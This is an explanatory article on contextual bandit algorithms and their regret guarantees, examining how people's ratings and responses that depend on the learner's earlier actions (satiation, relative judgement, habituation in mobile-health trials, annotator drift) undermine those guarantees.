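# Contextual bandits with repeated human feedback: when rewards depend on the learner's past actions

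## What a contextual bandit is and what its guarantees assume

A contextual bandit is a machine learning problem in which a program, called the learner, makes a long series of decisions and learns from the results. In each round, the learner observes a description of the situation (the context), picks one action from a menu and receives a numerical reward for it. It never finds out what the other actions would have earned. It aims to collect as much total reward as possible. "Bandit" is an old nickname for a slot machine, and the learner is like a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts, who has to spend coins on poor ones to find the good one. The version without context goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, and John Langford and Tong Zhang coined the name "contextual bandits" in 2007.

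Websites use contextual bandits to choose news stories, advertisements and products. *Between the Theory & Practice of Contextual Bandits in Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023), a lecture for an MIT course, describes them as the most widely deployed form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, Netflix and Spotify among their everyday users. The reward in these systems is usually a human reaction, such as a click, a purchase or time spent listening.

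Researchers developed most of the theory for settings where each visitor reacts to one thing and is then replaced by the next visitor. In other uses, the same people respond many times. A health app may message one person several times a day for months, and developers train language models on ratings that the same people supply repeatedly. Over time, these people can tire, recover, change their habits or leave. Whether the theory still holds when they do depends on exactly what it assumes, and the usual shorthand for the assumption, "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed), is too imprecise to settle that.

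### One round at a time

Take an app that tries to get one person to walk more. Five times a day it decides whether to send a short message suggesting a walk. A round goes like this:

1. The app observes the context: the time of day, the weather, the person's steps over the last hour.
2. It picks an action, to send or to stay silent.
3. It receives a reward, say 1 if the person walks within the next half hour and 0 otherwise.
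4. It updates its estimates and waits for the next round.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, described the same protocol for the front page of Yahoo!, with articles as actions and clicks as rewards. They stressed that the learner gets no feedback on the actions it did not choose. If the app sends a message and the person stays put, the app cannot tell whether sending nothing would have worked better. If it stopped sending messages after one failure at noon, it would never collect the data needed to reverse that decision. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks worse in order to learn about it.

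Regret measures how much reward all this learning costs. Write μ(a | x) for the average reward of action a in context x, as Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, does. The benchmark takes the action with the highest average in every context, and regret after T rounds is the total shortfall against it:

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(a | xₜ) − μ(aₜ | xₜ) ]

Suppose a message at noon raises the chance of a walk from 0.30 to 0.35. Each noon without a message then adds 0.05 to the regret. If the app never learns to send the message, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T ("linear regret"). If regret grows only like √T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which is what learning means here.

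### LinUCB and Thompson sampling

The simplest approach runs a separate bandit for every possible context. This fails when contexts contain more than a few measurements, because hardly any context occurs twice. Most practical methods therefore assume some structure, most commonly a linear reward model. In this model, the context is a vector x of d numbers, and the average reward of action a is xᵀθₐ, a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θₐ.

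LinUCB, the algorithm Li and colleagues introduced, estimates the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. For each action it keeps a matrix Aₐ, equal to the identity plus the sum of xxᵀ over the rounds in which it chose that action, and a vector bₐ, the sum of reward times x over the same rounds. The estimate is θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ. In each round the algorithm computes a score for every action,

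xᵀθ̂ₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x),

takes the action with the highest score, observes the reward and updates that action's matrix and vector. The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a confidence bonus, large when the learner has seen little of this action in contexts like x. The constant α sets how cautious the interval is.

Suppose there is a single constant feature, x = 1, and α = 1. If the app has sent 3 messages and 2 led to walks, then A = 4, the estimate is 2/4 = 0.50, the bonus is 1/√4 = 0.50, and the score is 1.00. Silence has led to 9 walks in 15 rounds, which gives an estimate of 0.56, a bonus of 0.25 and a score of 0.81. The app sends a message even though silence has the higher estimate, because messages have been tried less often and so get a larger bonus. After 99 messages the bonus has dropped to 0.10, and the score depends almost entirely on the estimate. In an offline replay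 of more than 33 million logged events from Yahoo!'s front page, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

Thompson sampling explores by randomizing its estimate of the weights. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) analyses a linear version in which each action has its own feature vector and all actions share one weight vector θ. The learner computes a ridge estimate θ̂ as before, but with one shared matrix B instead of a separate Aₐ for each action. It then draws a weight vector from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²B⁻¹, and takes the action that would be best if the drawn weights were the true ones. Where data are scarce, the draws vary widely, so the learner sometimes picks an action it has rarely tried. As data accumulate, the draws concentrate around θ̂. The algorithm uses the normal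 distribution only to choose actions, and the guarantee does not require normally distributed rewards.

Both approaches have regret bounds of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved a bound of order d√T for OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011). OFUL keeps a region of plausible weight vectors and acts on the most favourable one. Agrawal and Goyal obtained d√(dT) for Thompson sampling, a factor of √d worse than the best any algorithm can guarantee when the set of actions may be infinite. Abeille and colleagues removed that factor in 2025, according to the review of earlier work in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations* (2026). When the weights are actually drawn from the learner's normal prior, the bound in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian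 Bandit* (2026) is the sum of a one-off regret from exploring all d directions and a term of order d√T due to noise.

These guarantees are about the long run, but one person provides relatively few rounds. Five decisions a day for six months make about 900 rounds. With ten features, d√T is 300, a third of the number of rounds, before any constants or logarithms are included. Li lists such hidden constants among the reasons regret analysis gives only a "first-order answer".

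### What the proofs need

In Slivkins's version of the textbook assumption, each reward is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the current context and action and is the same in every round. This strong assumption is sufficient for the theorems, but many of them hold under weaker ones.

To see what they do use, let xₜ now stand for the feature vector of the action taken in round t, and let the noise ηₜ = rₜ − xₜᵀθ be the gap between the reward and its supposed average. Write V for λI plus the sum of all xₛxₛᵀ so far, where λ is the strength of the pull towards zero. Putting the linear model into the ridge formula gives the error of the estimate exactly:

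θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹ Σₛ ηₛxₛ − λV⁻¹θ

The last term is the small bias from shrinking the estimate towards zero, and it decreases in any direction the learner keeps exploring. Everything else depends on the sum of each round's noise times its features staying small compared with V.

Ordinary regression theory would handle that sum if the noise were independent of the features. In a bandit the two are dependent, because the learner chooses later actions based on earlier rewards. If the first few messages fall on bad days, the app sends fewer of them, and the unlucky results keep their weight for longer. Li and colleagues derived their interval by assuming that rewards are independent given the recorded features, but the algorithm's own choices violate this assumption. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues listed the LinUCB paper among several that had made this mistake.

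Their repair treats the sum as a martingale, a running total whose next increment averages zero given everything that has happened so far. For that they need only

E[ηₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, η₁, …, ηₜ₋₁] = 0

together with a limit on how often the noise is very large. Rewards between 0 and 1 meet the limit automatically. Under these conditions they proved that, with high probability and in all rounds at once, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate whose radius grows only with the logarithm of time. 

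The regret bound follows in two steps. If the true parameter lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner's optimistic score is never below the best action's true average reward, so the loss in any round is at most twice the bonus. The bonus cannot be large in many rounds, because each such round adds a lot of information to V. *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (Ziemann, 2024) still described the 2011 inequality as the most prevalent of its kind.

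Nothing in this argument restricts where the contexts come from. Agrawal and Goyal let an adversary pick them after watching every past action and reward. What they hold fixed is the link from context to average reward:

E[reward of a | current contexts, whole history] = E[reward of a | features of a] = xᵀθ

Once the features are known, the history adds nothing to the prediction. That equation is the real core of the linear guarantees.

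*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that two well-known reductions of the bandit problem to supervised learning also require independently drawn contexts, while a third, SquareCB, lets contexts depend on the past. In *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*, Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) drop the linear model and allow large classes of non-i.i.d. contexts, such as a customer base that shifts with the seasons. They also assume that the reward distribution stays the same for all time and that each reward is drawn independently of the past. Across this work, the assumption of independent contexts can often be dropped, but it is much harder to drop the assumption of a fixed relationship from context and action to average reward.

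Because the theorem allows adversarial contexts, it still applies when the app's own actions shape later contexts, as they do if the context includes the number of messages the app sent this week. But regret compares each action with the best action in the contexts that actually arose. If the app has pestered someone into ignoring it, no action earns much in the contexts that follow, so its regret there will be close to zero. Policy regret does count that damage, because it compares the app's rewards with those people would have given had the benchmark been followed from the start.

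### Three properties inside "i.i.d."

When "i.i.d." is applied to one person's reactions, it means that the noise is independent, the reward function stays the same, and past actions have no carry-over effects. Any one of these conditions can fail without the others.

If a person sleeps badly for a week and the app doesn't measure sleep, the noise in their responses is not independent. Disappointing responses then come in runs, so after two of them a third is likely, and the mean-zero condition fails too. Some dependence is harmless. If a bad night makes responses more erratic without changing their average, the martingale argument still works, provided the spread stays within the assumed limit.

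The reward function changes when, for example, the person takes a job with no lunch break and noon messages stop working. Whether a change counts as a change in the reward function or as correlated noise depends partly on the time scale. A bad week is noise in a year-long study, but it takes up half of a two-week study, where it counts as a change in the reward function.

Carry-over can break the guarantee even when there is no noise and the person's habits don't change. For example, a person might always walk after a message unless the app also sent one in the previous round. They would walk only after the first message if the app sent one every round, but after about half the messages if it decided each round by coin flip. If the context leaves out the previous action, the average reward of sending has no single value for LinUCB to estimate, because that average depends on how often the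 app sends.

A persistent shift in the average enters the error formula's noise sum in every round and does not cancel. As more data with the same shift arrive, the bonus keeps shrinking as if the shift canceled, so the interval narrows around a wrong estimate. In the single-feature app from before, the bonus after 99 messages is 0.10, so a lasting error of 0.20 lies well outside the interval.

All three properties are plausible when each visitor is new. One visitor's bad mood does not affect the next visitor's response, the average response of a large population usually changes slowly, and a person who has never seen the app cannot be tired of it. Li and colleagues were careful to call the i.i.d. assumption reasonable "for different users". Even for different users it is an approximation, since news goes stale and people share accounts.

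When the same person is there in every round, their moods last across rounds, their job and the season change over the months, and they remember yesterday's messages. In his lecture, Li describes problems from outside influences, such as seasons and the economy, and from repeated exposure or earlier medical treatment. He says the model's simplifying assumptions "almost never hold in practice" but are good enough in many applications. Slivkins likewise expects only periods of near-stationarity in practice, and recommends retraining often and giving old data less weight. He also points out that context can account for some of the change. For example, features that record that the Olympics are on can help explain a surge of interest in sport. Both are writing mainly about large services, where each person supplies a small fraction of the data, so their reassurance applies less to an app that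 learns from one person alone.

### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The standard model for actions with lasting effects is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action produces a reward and helps determine the next state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the contextual bandit as a special case in which the next context depends on neither the previous context nor the action. The learner's choices then affect its rewards and what it learns, but not the contexts that follow.

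This has a practical consequence. If a bandit learner knew all the averages, it could take the best immediate action every time and lose nothing. Such a policy is myopic. In an MDP the right action maximises

r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)],

where V is the value of future rewards from the next state onwards and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Setting γ to zero gives the myopic rule back. Say a message adds 0.05 to the chance of a walk now and takes 0.02 off the chance in each of the next four rounds. The myopic app sends it. An app that counts the later rounds in full sees a net loss of 0.03 and stays silent.

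Adding recent actions to the context can correct the errors in the estimates, but the app may still ignore how its choices affect later rewards. *Bellman-Centric Learning* (Liu and Jia, 2026) studies a model in which the last M actions form a state, the state transforms a fixed set of unknown weights through a known matrix, and the remaining noise has mean zero given the history. Learning the weights is then an ordinary linear bandit problem. Choosing actions well also requires planning, because each action affects the state in later rounds. Liu and Jia note that a myopic bandit, which considers only the immediate reward, can suffer linear regret.

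The analysis is harder when the state is hidden, as fatigue usually is. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) models an unobserved state affected by both actions and random shocks. A shock in the morning lowers the rewards the learner sees, and those rewards influence the action it chooses in the afternoon. The shock is still affecting the state when the reward for that action arrives. The remaining noise is therefore correlated with the chosen action, so the standard martingale argument no longer applies to it. The paper bounds that part of the noise separately.

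### Exogenous and endogenous change

Liu and Jia, like Hwang and colleagues, call changes in rewards either exogenous or endogenous. Exogenous change would have happened whatever the learner did, as when winter comes or the person changes jobs. The learner's own earlier actions cause endogenous change, as when a run of messages wears the person out. Bandit researchers have long called problems with exogenous change "restless" and problems with endogenous change "rested", and *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) uses the same terms. The taxonomy in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes passive from active drivers of change and includes a hybrid class for cases where both operate.

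With a single person, the natural guess is a hybrid, where both past messages and outside conditions affect responses. Suppose responses to the walking app fall by half between January and March. The messages may have become tiresome, the weather may have turned, or both. If the app sent messages at a steady rate throughout, its log can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show how the person would have responded to a different schedule. Finding that out requires the schedule to vary for reasons unrelated to the person's condition, and the cleanest way to do this is to assign messages at random in an experiment.

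## Evidence that a person's ratings depend on what came before

Researchers have tested whether people's responses depend on what came before, using people who were reading comics, training a virtual dog or receiving walking suggestions on their phones. In the comics and dog experiments, they varied what people had seen earlier and compared their reactions to the same thing. In the phone trial, they randomized every suggestion for six weeks, so they could track the effect of a suggestion over that time.

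### The same comics in a different order

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's average ratings stay fixed, as bandit theory assumes. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to read 50 comics in under half an hour and rate their enjoyment of each from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series: a family strip, an office strip, a gag strip, and two sets of political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal. In bandit terms, each series was an action and each score a reward. The researchers chose comics because they are quick to read and few people have strong feelings about them beforehand. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each comic and answer a question about it, such as how many characters it contained. Of the 360 people who finished,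 316 answered enough of these questions correctly to be included in the analysis.

Most of the 316 participants read comics that they chose themselves or that a bandit algorithm chose for them. The test of fixed averages uses the other 78. Forty saw the series in rotation, one comic from each in turn, ten times over. The remaining 38 saw them in blocks, ten comics from one series, then ten from the next. Both groups read the same 50 comics, in the same order within each series. If each series had a fixed average rating, the two groups' ratings should have differed only by chance.

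The table gives the average score in rotation minus the average score in blocks. Heavy readers are the 33 people who read comics every day, and light readers are the other 45.

| Series | All readers | 95% interval | Light readers | Heavy readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | +0.57 | 0.30 to 0.84 | +1.48 | −0.66 |
| Political (conservative) | +0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
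| Family | +0.29 | 0.04 to 0.55 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | +0.13 | −0.10 to 0.37 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| Office | +0.05 | −0.20 to 0.29 | +0.55 | −0.65 |

Leqi and colleagues report significant differences for the family strip and both political series, at a 10% level corrected for running five tests. The overall differences are modest, but they combine larger differences in opposite directions. Light readers rated every series higher in rotation, while heavy readers rated every series higher in blocks.

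The intervals are probably too narrow. They come from resampling individual scores as if each came from a different person, but someone who scores generously does so ten times in every series. The reported totals allow a rough correction. In the rotation group, people's total scores over the 50 comics ranged from about 216 to 417, which implies a standard deviation of roughly one point between people's average scores. With groups of 40 and 38, that variation alone gives an interval of about ±0.45, compared with the ±0.27 reported for the liberal cartoons. After this correction, the difference of 0.57 is still unlikely to be chance, 0.45 is borderline and 0.29 could easily be chance. The light readers' differences of 1.27 and 1.48 are still very unlikely to be chance, but the heavy readers' preference for blocks might be. It also means little that all five series differ in the same direction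 within each group of readers, because a few generous raters on one schedule would raise its scores for every series.

Since the researchers assigned schedules at random, any difference not due to chance must come from the order of the comics. Order could matter in several ways. Readers may tire of ten political cartoons in a row. A political cartoon may also seem funnier after a family strip than after another political cartoon. In the block schedule, readers may be bored by the time they reach the last series, after 40 comics.

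Boredom alone can't explain the light readers' results. A mood that sank steadily through the session would raise ratings for whichever series came first in the blocks and lower them for whichever came last, and these effects would roughly cancel across the five series. The light readers preferred rotation for all five. The remaining explanations are repetition and contrast. This design can't separate them because rotation reduces repetition by putting other series in between. A third group that read one series with blank pauses between comics would help separate them. Leqi and colleagues suggest adding a fully random sequence and concede that few people read 50 comics in one sitting.

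While a bandit algorithm explores, it tends to mix the series, much like the rotation schedule. Once it has found a favourite, it tends to show that series over and over. For a light reader, the averages it estimated while exploring would be too high for the long run of repeats that follows.

### Praise that depends on what the learner used to do

The comics readers judged separate items, but people who teach a learner judge its behaviour and may compare each action with earlier ones. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider ranging from punishment (−50) through doing nothing (0) to praise and treats (+50).

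The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs, each group of trainers saw a bad, alright or good dog. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour, so all the trainers judged the same first step, from the same square, after the same number of runs.

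Trainers who had watched a bad dog rated that step +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 for those who had watched an alright dog and −10.8 for those who had watched a good dog. Ratings varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20. Even so, the bad-dog group differed reliably from each of the other two groups, while the alright-dog and good-dog groups did not differ reliably from each other.

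Tiredness could explain why earlier researchers saw trainers give less feedback as training went on, but it can't explain the dog result, because all three groups had done the same amount of training. However, the researchers told participants beforehand how good their dog was and showed them examples, so the trainers' reactions may reflect what they had been told as well as what they had watched. Either way, the detour has no single average reward for a learner that records only the dog's position and action.

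MacGlashan and colleagues responded with a learning algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the learner's current behaviour:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, which gives the probability π(s, a) that it takes action a in state s. Q is the total future reward from taking action a now and following π afterwards. V is the average of Q over the actions the learner would take under π.

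Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. If a dog always walks through the green, V is 0, so the detour has an advantage of +6 and deserves praise. If the dog always takes the shortest permitted route, V is 10, so the same detour has an advantage of −4.

The formula also explains why praise fades. If a dog takes the shortest route with probability p and the detour otherwise, then V = 10p + 6(1 − p), and the advantage of the shortest route is 10 − V = 4(1 − p). This advantage falls from 4 when the dog never takes the route to 2 when it takes it half the time and 0 when it always does. A trainer who follows this rule therefore stops praising an action once the learner has mastered it.

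COACH uses the feedback f to adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for how often the learner takes the action. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its probability unchanged, so the trainer can stop praising an action the learner has mastered without making it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average.

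Their experiment only partly fits that condition. For a dog that already takes the detour, the detour has an advantage of zero, yet the trainers in that group gave it the lowest average score of all. Perhaps they were punishing the dog for failing to improve. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on past behaviour, but weaker evidence that it follows this formula.

TAMER, an older algorithm that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is based on the opposite assumption, that feedback depends only on the quality of the action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) therefore classifies it as "policy-independent". TAMER fits a function to all the feedback so far by least squares and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. LinUCB works similarly but adds an exploration bonus, so TAMER's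 failures are relevant to bandits too.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced one such failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay put whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay by giving it many rapid rewards, which the software summed into one large number. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. They then gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove forward.

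The robot drives off because of the least-squares fit. If the rapid rewards have put the value of staying at 10 and the value of driving forward is 6, a single reward of 1 counts as evidence that staying is worth much less than 10. Once the estimate for staying falls below 6, the robot drives forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The researchers also trained the robot in five behaviours. COACH learned each of them in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three and failed on the two that required combining earlier lessons. This was more a demonstration than a fair comparison, because the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and deliberately let praise fade, which is the style COACH was built for. Other trainers may not do this. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions, some mostly punished mistakes and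 some did little of either. They also cite a study in which researchers changed what a trainer's silence meant by changing the instructions. An algorithm that assumes one style of feedback can therefore fail with a trainer who uses another.

### A walking suggestion that wears off

The comics and dog experiments used single short tasks, but HeartSteps V1, a trial of an app much like the walking app described earlier, lasted 42 days. Seewald, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials*, report that 37 sedentary adults completed it, each wearing a wristband that counted steps. Five times a day, the app chose at random between a suggestion to walk (probability 0.3), a suggestion to stand up or stretch (0.3) and nothing (0.4). The main outcome was the number of steps taken in the next 30 minutes. So few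 participants were enough because each supplied 210 decision points, which let the researchers compare moments with and without a suggestion within the same person.

Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalysed the trial. In a model where the effect changes linearly over time, a walking suggestion at the start raised the logarithm of the step count by 0.730, roughly doubling the number of steps. The effect then fell by 0.005 with each decision point. By the hundredth, on day 20, it was 0.23, or about 26% more steps. The estimated effect reaches zero around day 29, and Seewald and colleagues likewise report that they could no longer detect an effect by then. The estimate then becomes negative, but this may only reflect the choice of a linear model.

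A walking suggestion raised steps by about 22% on average over the whole trial. If a bandit assumed a fixed effect, its estimate would move towards that average, which is far too low for the first week and too high for the last.

Recording more context would not have solved the problem. Yu and Qian found that suggestions worked better on weekdays and when the person had recently been sitting still. Even under those conditions, the suggestions worked mainly during the first quarter of the trial.

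The evidence on stand-up suggestions is less clear. In a minute-by-minute analysis, they at first had a larger effect than walking suggestions but lost it faster, and Yu and Qian suggest that people got used to them particularly quickly. But in Yu and Qian's analysis of total steps over 30 minutes, the initial effect was smaller than for walking suggestions and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no clear effect that could wear off.

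Because the walking suggestions were randomized, we can tell that their effect shrank. The cause is unclear because every participant had the same 60% chance of a suggestion throughout. People may have tired of the messages or lost interest in a new gadget. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) gives habituation and the burden of treatment as reasons to test whether the effect changes over the days of the study.

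Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) provide some more direct evidence that the suggestions themselves were responsible. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, they used the V1 data to design the follow-up trial, HeartSteps V2, and reported that when people had recently received more suggestions, the next one appeared to have a smaller effect and later rewards were lower. Because the app had drawn the suggestions at random, some of the variation in recent suggestions was due to chance. This points towards endogenous change, although a constant 60% chance produces only modest differences in how many suggestions people receive.

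A newer trial had less consistent results. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, 2026) analysed 108 people in cardiac rehabilitation who took part for six months. Four times a day, each had a 25% chance of receiving a text, usually one encouraging light activity. In the first 30 days, a text raised steps over the next hour by 17% for people with a Fitbit (95% interval 7% to 28%) and by 10% for people with an Apple Watch (−1% to 20%). After that, the results differed between the two devices. This trial sent less than one text a day, whereas HeartSteps made about three suggestions, and its participants had a medical reason to exercise. The effects of other apps may not fade at the rate seen in HeartSteps.

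### What changes in the person

Several psychological mechanisms could produce results like these. Satiation is a drop in enjoyment from having the same thing repeatedly, such as dinner at the same restaurant three nights in a row. Habituation is a weaker response to a repeated stimulus, whether or not the person ever enjoyed it. For example, someone may stop noticing their phone buzzing after a few weeks. Sensitization is a response that grows stronger with repetition. Leqi and colleagues give the related example of a listener who develops a taste for a genre by hearing more of it.

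In relative judgement, people score something by comparing it with what they have recently seen or have come to expect, as the dog trainers did. An excellent item can lower the score of the next one, even when no item is repeated. Fatigue is a general loss of attention or effort that affects reactions to everything, including things the person has never seen before.

Each of these calls for a different response from the learner. If a reader is satiated with political cartoons, a family strip should help. If the reader is tired, no comic will help much, and the learner should stop for the day. If a taste is still developing, switching away after a few lukewarm scores would be a mistake. Falling scores for one action fit satiation, habituation and fatigue equally well. To tell them apart, the learner has to try another action, or pause for a while, and see whether the scores recover.

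### Drift among people who label data

AI developers rely on people who label images or compare chatbot answers for hours or weeks, and several 2026 studies measured how consistent these annotators are over time. The researchers observed annotators without varying what they had seen earlier, so the studies can reveal change but provide little evidence about its cause.

The clearest signs of decline come from tasks with right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identifies nine annotators in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which people sorted small images into ten categories. All nine had passed the attention checks, but their accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. The paper selected them for this decline, so the finding shows that such drops happen but not how common they are. The paper also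 cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

Working faster is not necessarily a sign of fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and the annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Although both changes look like flagging attention, the extra speed may have come from practice, since the annotators had spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

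Drift can also be sudden. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages from research papers as annoying or not, with some passages secretly repeated. They kept their original label for 61 and 67 of 80 repeats. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's was flat within each of two batches but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% for preprints from 2026. The annotators labelled the batches on different days. An algorithm designed for gradual change would adapt too slowly to such a jump.

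In other studies, people changed their answers without any clear trend. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between about 57% and 79%. The researchers then dropped the judgements in which people had found one answer only slightly better, because those were the least repeatable. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) followed one person who divided the same texts into stages of a conflict several times, months apart. The person placed the boundaries between stages fairly consistently but labelled the stages differently, and the disagreements weren't confined to a few hard passages.

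Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report the largest swings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They searched PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of "Hello" and a standard greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers argue that in cases like this the person has no real preference to report.

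If someone's scores for a greeting vary independently of what came before, the inconsistency is noise that averages out, and the bandit only needs more data. It is a bigger problem when a trainer reliably lowers an action's score because the learner has improved, even if the trainer considers each score carefully.

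## What a learner loses when it ignores the history

When ratings depend on earlier actions, a learner can lose reward because its estimates are wrong, or because they are right but leave out harm in later rounds. The two invented examples below each show one of these losses. Both are noise-free, and the person's way of reacting never changes, so the whole loss comes from carry-over.

### An option that pays less when repeated

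Option A gives a reward of 0.9 if the learner did not choose it in the previous round and 0.3 if it did. Option B always gives 0.5. For example, A could be a political cartoon that is funny only when it follows something different, and B a family comic strip that is equally funny every time.

A learner that always uses A earns 0.9 once and 0.3 in every later round. One that always uses B earns 0.5 a round. Alternating earns 0.9 and 0.5 in turn, which averages 0.7 a round, and no schedule does better. Using A every third round averages 0.63, and using A twice in a row earns 0.3 in the second round, when B would have earned 0.5.

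A UCB (upper confidence bound) learner works like LinUCB but here records no context, so it keeps one average reward for each option. Once both confidence bonuses are small, it picks the option with the higher average. If that is A, the learner uses A repeatedly, each repeat yields 0.3, and A's average falls until the learner switches to B. The next time it tries A, the reward is 0.9 and A's average rises again. A's average therefore settles at about 0.5, the same as B's, and the learner gets about 0.5 a round whichever option it uses. A typical stretch is three rounds of A, with rewards of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and then a few rounds of B.

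The problem is the schedule, and more data won't fix it, because 0.5 is A's true average under that schedule. If the learner picked A at random in a third of the rounds, A's average reward would be 0.7 and the learner would average 0.57 a round. UCB can't keep choosing A that rarely, because an average of 0.7 makes it choose A more often, which lowers the average again.

The remedy is to record in the context whether A was just used. A's average reward is 0.9 if it was not just used and 0.3 if it was, while B's is 0.5 in both cases. These averages no longer depend on the schedule, so LinUCB can learn them, even though its own actions now determine the next context. It then alternates between A and B, for an average reward of 0.7.

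This repair works only because the best immediate action is also the best one in the long run. Suppose A gave a reward of 0.6 instead of 0.3 when repeated. The learner would estimate every reward correctly and choose A in every round, because 0.6 is higher than B's 0.5. It would average 0.6 per round, while alternating would still average 0.7. Repeating A instead of choosing B gains 0.1 now but loses 0.3 in the next round, when A gives 0.6 instead of 0.9.

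### A message that costs more than it earns

In the second example, the reward is 1.0, plus 0.2 if the app sends a message now, minus 0.3 if it sent one in the previous round.

| | Send now | Stay silent now |
|---|---|---|
| No message in the previous round | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Message in the previous round | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In both rows of the table, sending earns 0.2 more than not sending, so a myopic learner sends every time, even when it has the exact values. It earns 0.9 a round, while an app that never sent anything would earn 1.0. Over the 900 rounds of a six-month walking study, the learner would earn 90 fewer units of reward than that app.

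Extra context does not help here. The learner can use the record of the last message to see how much that message lowers the current reward, but the present message lowers the reward in the next round. By then the 0.3 reduction applies equally to both actions, so it does not affect the comparison between them. Forgetting old data, a common remedy for drift, also fails because the rewards in the table never change.

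A learner that plans ahead, as in a Markov decision process, can get this right. If it discounts the next round's reward by a factor of γ, sending a message is worth 0.2 − 0.3γ, so it sends one only if γ is below two thirds.

### How ordinary regret misleads

A learner that always sends loses reward in every round, yet its ordinary regret is zero. Without context, regret compares the learner's reward with what the best single action would have earned. When rewards depend on past actions, that amount depends on which history is assumed. Ordinary regret keeps the learner's actual history and changes only the current action.

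In the first example's alternating sequence, A would give a reward of 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.3 in the other half. Ordinary regret therefore uses 0.6 per round as the average reward for "always A". If the learner had actually chosen A in every round, it would have received 0.3 per round.

| What the learner does | It earns | Compared with | Credited by ordinary regret | Would really earn |
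|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates A and B | 0.7 | Always A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Alternates A and B | 0.7 | Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always sends | 0.9 | Never sending | 0.7 | 1.0 |

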